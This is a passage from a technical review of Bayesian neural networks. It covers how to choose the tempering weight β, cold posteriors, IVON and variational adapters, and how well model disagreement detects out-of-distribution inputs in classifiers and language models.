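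Training all five ensemble members took 1.3 hours on the full titanium dioxide set, about the same as the 1.2 hours for one mean-field network. Predicting the test set took 0.03 seconds with the ensemble and 0.64 seconds with the mean-field network, which needed 20 samples. The networks are tiny, with two layers of 15 units, and the study has no separate set of unfamiliar inputs, so it supports deep ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates but provides little evidence about OOD detection.

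Posterior sampling can beat deep ensembles on small problems. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that each sampled ensemble member took 8 to 12 times as long as an ordinary one. But on a small dataset of radar signals, a single sampled member was 94.4% accurate, while 8,000 ordinary networks together reached 91.5% and had a worse log-likelihood. Adding more ordinary networks would hardly have closed that gap. This comparison did not include detection of unfamiliar inputs either.

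Samples from a variational posterior may add much less. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), a small model trained with IVON had an average accuracy of 80.7% on 170 tabular datasets, whether it used only the mean weights or averaged 64 sampled networks. Sampling did not significantly improve the log-likelihood either.

Disagreement can still be useful when it comes from separately trained networks. Toure and Stephens trained an ensemble of five on intensive-care patient records and tested whether it could recognise newborns as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.701 with confidence as the score and 0.752 with mutual information. This result fits the conjecture better than most of the image results, but it comes from a single ensemble and the AUROC is modest.

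### Detectors for a single network

The alternative that takes the least compute is to calculate a better score from an ordinary trained network without changing the network. *SABRE* (2026) divides these "post-hoc" detectors into those that use the network's outputs and those that use its internal features.

The best-known output score after plain confidence is the energy score, −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where the z's are the logits. A higher value suggests an unfamiliar input. The score is −5.0 for the logits (5, 0) and −1.0 for (0.5, 0). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls it the free energy of the logits. It has the same form as −log Z, the minimum of the training objective at β = 1, but it sums over the classes for one input, whereas Z integrates over all weights. The energy score can also be computed for a network trained without a complexity term.

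The feature scores include the distance to the nearest training examples and the Mahalanobis method, which detected house numbers much better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did in the study by Izmailov and colleagues. Some detectors combine several scores, and *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its combination beat existing post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These methods take one run of one network, and some also search through stored features. They don't change the classifier's weights, so its accuracy stays the same.

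The same scores can also be computed from the averaged logits of a posterior ensemble. Bayesian networks outperformed ordinary ones this way in Raina and Schmah's small-data experiments. With large training sets, there is little evidence that the averaging helps enough to justify 20 or more runs per image.

Recent benchmarks suggest that single-network detectors are less reliable than their published scores imply. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. With a strong modern classifier and the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each benchmark, the FPR@95 on these images was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, a recent hand-checked benchmark, and 1.3 times as high as on the hardest of the other benchmarks. Because these images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector can't use differences between datasets to identify them, as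 it may have done in the TinyImageNet test. Posterior ensembles and methods trained on outliers would face the same difficulty.

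## How is the weight chosen, and does the method work on large models?

The usual way to choose β is to train with several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out familiar data. If p̄_β is the average prediction of networks sampled after training with weight β, the rule picks the β that minimises

−Σⱼ log p̄_β(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the validation examples. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part of the training data held out each time. Some users minimise the ECE instead, which also requires a minimum accuracy, since a useless classifier can be perfectly calibrated.

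Even with the likelihood, the chosen value can be erratic. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes and fitted a linear regression with two coefficients to each dataset. When the model was correct, cross-validation chose a β of effectively zero for about half of the datasets. For the rest, the chosen β grew roughly as n^0.63, where n is the number of examples. Two users with data from the same source could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much to trust the data.

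In a second version, the model omitted a relevant feature, so the true noise variance was 2 while the model assumed 1. The β chosen by cross-validation then grew roughly in proportion to n, and the posterior stopped narrowing as data accumulated. This is probably because a wide posterior adds the missing noise variance to the predictions. That improves predictions on familiar inputs, but the disagreement between sampled models no longer measures the uncertainty that more data could remove.

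### SafeBayes

Peter Grünwald designed the SafeBayes algorithm for models that are wrong. It goes through the training examples in order. At example i, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier examples and records the average loss of models drawn from it. It then picks the β, from 1 upwards, with the lowest total:

Σᵢ E[−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)], with w drawn from the posterior given examples 1 to i − 1

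Ordinary validation measures the loss of the average prediction, whereas SafeBayes averages the losses of the individual models. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label. Their average prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but their average loss is 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only because its members' errors cancel, which can happen when no member is close to the truth. Giving each example less weight makes the posterior slower to settle on such a mixture.

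Most users of neural networks want a β below 1, which SafeBayes cannot choose. On a survey of American wages, Ray and colleagues found that SafeBayes nearly always chose a value close to 1, the bottom of its range, while cross-validation of the likelihood always chose a β of effectively zero. SafeBayes also needs a new posterior for every example and every candidate β. For the largest simulated datasets, with 5,000 examples, Ray and colleagues had to cut the number of SafeBayes runs from 1,000 to 100, even though the model had only two coefficients.

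### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error on new data without assuming that the model is right. One of the bounds in Alquier's tutorial applies to any loss between 0 and 1, such as a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. Let L be the number of training errors and let λ be a positive number fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every weight distribution q satisfies

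average error on new data ≤ E_q[L]/n + [KL(q || p) + log(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n)

Multiplying the right-hand side by n gives the free energy with β = n/λ, plus terms that do not depend on q. The λ that makes the bound tightest corresponds to

β = √( n / (8 [KL(q || p) + log(1/δ)]) )

Nothing in this formula favours β = 1. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a complexity term of 500 nats, it gives β = 3.5, and the bound is 7 percentage points above the training error. With 5,000 nats, β is 1.1 and the gap is 22 points. If a mean-field network has a million weights that cost half a nat each, β is 0.11, but the gap exceeds 100 points and the bound is useless. (The KL divergence depends on the data, so in practice one tries several values of λ and accepts a slightly weaker bound.)

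These values of β do not carry over directly to ordinary training, because L here counts errors instead of adding up log-likelihoods. The bound also applies to the average error of single networks, not the error of their ensemble. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* proposes a way to learn cold posteriors with tight guarantees on generalisation. But guarantees like the bound above hold only for new data from the training distribution, so they do not cover unfamiliar inputs.

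### Counting parameters

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, propose a rule that needs no search. For a network with D parameters and n training examples, they multiply the log-likelihood by D/n, which is the same as setting

β = n/D

A network with 1 million parameters and 50,000 training examples has 20 parameters per example, so β = 0.05. Setting β this way has the same effect as copying the training set until there are as many examples as parameters.

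They justify it with a regression on D random cosine features, which approximates a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. Their q uses a single variance for all the weights. If the prior variance of both the weights and the output is 1, and the noise variance is σ², the best value is

variance of each weight = 1 / (1 + n/(βDσ²))

With 20 examples, σ² = 0.01 and β = 1, the variance is 0.34 for 1,024 features and 0.998 for a million, so the data then have almost no effect on it. With β = n/D, the variance is 1/(1 + 1/σ²) = 0.0099 for any number of features D.

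This fixes the fit near the data, but Harvey and colleagues note that the variance far from the data is too low. The feature vectors all have nearly the same length, and q gives every weight the same variance, so the predictive variance is about 0.0099 at every input, whereas the exact posterior's would return to about 1 far from the data. A detector based on this q's variance would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5, whatever the value of β.

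Their main experiments fine-tuned pretrained image and text classifiers and learned the width of the prior along with the weights. With a ResNet-50 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 28.6% at β = 1 and 87.3% with the rule. The ECE also fell. The table shows it for ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier with about 28 million weights:

| CIFAR-10 photographs | β from the rule | ECE at β = 1 | ECE with the rule |
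|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000036 | 59.7% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.000036 | 43.9% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00036 | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| 50,000 | 0.0018 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

For a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 photographs, a conventional search over the prior and the learning rate took 88.5 hours, while the new method took 2.2 hours and still tried four learning rates. The conventional search was slightly more accurate (97.3% against 96.8%) and had a lower negative log-likelihood (0.09 against 0.12). Harvey and colleagues measured accuracy using only the means of q, because averaging ten sampled networks gave similar results. Their experiments therefore support using the rule to fit a classifier, but do not test whether disagreement among sampled networks can identify unfamiliar inputs.

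The rule is intended for networks with far more parameters than examples. With 10,000 parameters and 50,000 examples, it would give β = 5, which makes a mean-field network underfit more. β also depends on how one counts parameters, since adding unused weights lowers it without changing what the network can compute. Zhang and Randrianarisoa showed that a β of the order this rule gives cannot recover the exact posterior's mean in wide linear networks.

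### When the choice hardly matters

With enough data, β may have almost no effect on predictions. The earlier example estimated one number from measurements with noise variance 1. After ten measurements, the predicted variance of the next one is 1.01 at β = 0.1 and 1.5 at β = 10. After 1,000 measurements, the two values are 1.0001 and 1.0099.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove more generally that as the data grow, the tempered predictions converge to those of the best single parameter value, at every β between two fixed positive limits. The model need not be correct, but small parameter changes near the best value must change the predictions only slightly. The posterior must also concentrate around that value, and the maximum-likelihood estimate must converge to it.

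Many values of β then predict equally well, so the search for the best one is ill-defined. This helps explain why the choices were erratic in Ray and colleagues' simulations. McLatchie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small samples, where cross-validation mostly chose either the prior or the single best estimate.

The choice can also matter most when samples are small. If an event has a probability of 0.6, there is a 1% chance that it will not occur in any of five trials, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability will then be zero. Any β above zero, with a sensible prior, avoids this mistake.

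McLatchie and colleagues point out that Bayesian neural networks never meet the conditions they assume, although they suspect that weaker conditions would be enough. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, so no single setting of the weights is best and the posterior cannot concentrate on one. The CIFAR-10 experiments with augmentation show that T can still change accuracy by several points with 50,000 examples. The choice of T also matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with very little data. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested their Q-learning agents on a task designed to reward exploration, where uncertainty should be most useful, and an ensemble at T = 0 beat the Bayes posterior.

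The theorem also concerns predictions, not disagreement among the sampled estimates. In the example with 1,000 measurements, raising β from 0.1 to 10 changes the expected log-likelihood by less than 0.0001 nats per prediction but multiplies the variance of the sampled estimates by 99. The two settings would be hard to tell apart on a validation set, but a detector with a fixed threshold on that variance would behave very differently.

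### Replacing the temperature with a prior

Cooling a classifier makes it more confident on its training data. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* tests whether a suitable prior can do the same at T = 1. Widening the usual Gaussian prior makes networks drawn from the prior more confident, but the posterior at T = 1 had low confidence at every width tested.

The proposed alternative, called DirClip, acts on the class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the network gives each training photograph. It adds to the log-prior

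(α − 1) Σₖ max(log pₖ, v)

With α below 1, this rewards very small probabilities for some classes, whichever class is correct. The limit v, such as −50, caps the reward. Without it, the network could increase the reward indefinitely by enlarging its weights, and no valid posterior would exist.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering α raised test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to a cold posterior's accuracy. But with α below 0.8, training from random weights collapsed to 10% accuracy, because the prior can reinforce whichever wrong class a network starts with. Starting from a network that already classified every training photograph correctly avoided this. The sampled networks were also sometimes extremely confident and wrong, so the ensemble needed about 200 networks to reach a good likelihood, compared with about 20 for the cold posterior.

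A second prior explains the link to cooling more directly. It multiplies the likelihood of each label by the network's confidence (its highest class probability) raised to the power 1/T − 1. If the correct class has the highest probability, say 0.8, then at T = 0.1 the product is 0.8⁹ × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰, which is the tempered likelihood. If a wrong class has probability 0.8 and the correct one 0.2, the product is 0.027, whereas the tempered likelihood is 0.0000001. The prior therefore barely penalises confident mistakes, and samplers get stuck at them.

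So a cold posterior approximates a legitimate prior belief that the labels are reliable, and is much easier to sample. Both priors apply only to the training photographs and don't specify how confident the network should be on unfamiliar ones.

### Tuning β for unfamiliar inputs

All these rules evaluate β on the training distribution. In the two-weight example, every validation input lies along the diagonal, so the validation likelihood depends only on the variance in that direction. The variance perpendicular to the diagonal could be 0.01 or 100 without changing the likelihood. A model trained with a β chosen this way may still detect unfamiliar inputs well, but the validation data cannot guarantee it, as de Mathelin and colleagues found with the traffic cameras.

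The obvious alternative is to collect some outliers and choose the β or T with the highest AUROC. The result then depends on the outliers. The earlier two-class example, in which low confidence serves as the warning, shows this once a second kind of unfamiliar photograph (kind B) is added. The mean and variance describe the difference between the two logits across the sampled networks:

| Photographs | Mean | Variance at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
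|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Outliers of kind A | 4 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Outliers of kind B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Warming the posterior makes kind A detectable, as before. The networks agree about kind B, which is detectable only through its lower average. A user who tunes on A will choose T = 10 and miss B, while one who tunes on B will choose T = 1 and miss A. Testing on more outliers of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. It is safer to tune on several kinds and keep others for the final test, though even this covers only the kinds that someone has collected.

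### ImageNet and GPT-2

Until 2024 there was little evidence that variational training could match ordinary training on large networks. Shen and colleagues then provided such evidence using IVON, the optimiser that gets its variances from a running estimate of the curvature. Except when fine-tuning on small datasets, they multiplied the average loss by the number of examples, which corresponds to β = 1.

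The table compares it with two ordinary optimisers, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The networks are ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

| Method | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, means only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
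| IVON, 64 sampled networks | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

Sampling made little difference to accuracy but greatly improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, the means alone were less well calibrated than SGD, but averaging 64 networks, which requires 64 runs per photograph, cut the ECE by a factor of seven.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on about 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. With 773 million weights, IVON reached 12.6 and AdamW 13.0; with 125 million, they reached 17.9 and 18.1. The gains are modest, but they show that variational training at this scale need not reduce accuracy.

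The ImageNet result is also evidence against β = n/D as a universal rule. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, so there are again about 20 weights per photograph. The rule would give β = 0.05, but IVON did well at β = 1. IVON differs from the method of Harvey and colleagues in that it learns a separate variance for each weight and uses ordinary weight decay as its prior. With 1.3 million examples and a typical weight decay of 0.0001, this prior has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it is much narrower than the N(0, 1) prior with which Wenzel and colleagues found poor results at T = 1. The user still has to choose the weight decay, so part of the tuning has moved from β to the prior.

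Varying β in IVON is easy to get wrong. Increasing the multiplier on the loss while leaving the weight decay fixed shrinks every variance by the same factor, including those of weights that the data do not constrain, which produces a cold posterior rather than likelihood tempering.

The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is weaker than the evidence on calibration. In the comparison by Fadel and colleagues, IVON at β = 1 beat an ordinary network on digits and clothing but not on CIFAR-10.

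### Adapters for language models

Modern language models have billions of weights, and storing a variance for each one takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter freezes the pretrained model and learns a small correction instead. If W is a frozen weight matrix, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. A variational adapter learns a mean and a variance for each adapter weight by minimising the usual free energy. Because the adapter is so small, storing the variances takes very little extra memory.

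β still has to be chosen. If the adapters have 5 million weights in total and the fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples, the rule of Harvey and colleagues gives β = 0.002. For fine-tuning all 8 billion weights of the same model on the same data, it gives β = 0.00000125. The rule comes from a different kind of model, so both figures are at most starting points for a search.

The method's main drawback is the extra computation needed for prediction. Each sampled adapter changes the activity in all later layers, so ten samples take nearly ten times the computation for every token. Placing the adapters only in the last layers reduces the computation, because the samples can share the results from the earlier layers.

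The frozen weights also limit what disagreement can reveal, because the pretrained model is the same in every sample and only the correction varies. Suppose B is fixed and every weight in A has the same variance v. For incoming activity x, the adapter then adds variance proportional to v‖x‖² to each output. Many language models rescale the activity to a nearly constant size before each layer, so this variance would be almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar text. To distinguish them, the adapter must learn different variances for different directions, as in the two-weight example. A mean-field distribution is poorly suited to this, because many pairs of B and A have the same product, and their weights are strongly correlated in the posterior.

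Sommer and Rügamer recommend testing sampling methods on adapters because they are larger than toy networks but small enough for flexible inference. They cite an experiment in which Duffield and colleagues (2025) trained 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. With a Langevin-type sampler, the AUROC for unfamiliar text was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training, but the average loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40, a 22% increase in perplexity. Smaller networks show the same trade-off between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting well on familiar ones. The result is promising for Bayesian detection in language models, but it comes from sampling, so it does not show that a variational adapter would do as well.

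### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, we can list the training photographs and treat pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. This is much harder for a language model, because its training text covers most subjects and is often secret. A test set intended to be unfamiliar may already be in it. Defining unfamiliar text as text outside the model's support also fails, because the softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero. Low probability alone doesn't identify unfamiliar text either, because it depends on length. At a perplexity of 12.6, a typical passage of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, even if its subject is ordinary.

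A text can also be unfamiliar relative to the pretraining data or only to the fine-tuning data. If a company fine-tunes a model on medical questions, a question about contract law is outside the fine-tuning data, but the pretrained model may answer it well. An adapter's posterior depends on the fine-tuning data, so at best it can help detect text that is unfamiliar relative to that data. A warning about the contract question would be correct if the company wants the model to answer only medical questions, but a false alarm if it only wants to avoid wrong answers.

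The opposite case, a probable input that the model cannot answer reliably, is more dangerous. A question about an obscure person's birthday uses common words in a common form, so it is probable under p(x), but the training text may not contain the answer. A detector of improbable inputs will probably not flag it. Disagreement between sampled networks could still help if each network gave a different date, but if only the adapter varies, they may all give the same one.

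Measuring that disagreement is also harder for a language model than for a classifier. One sampled network might begin its answer with "Paris" and another with "The capital is Paris". The networks assign conflicting probabilities to the first token although their answers agree, so a score based on single tokens would raise a false alarm. Anyone evaluating such a model has to specify which answers count as the same and whether a warning should mean an unusual question, a question outside the intended use or an answer that is likely to be wrong.
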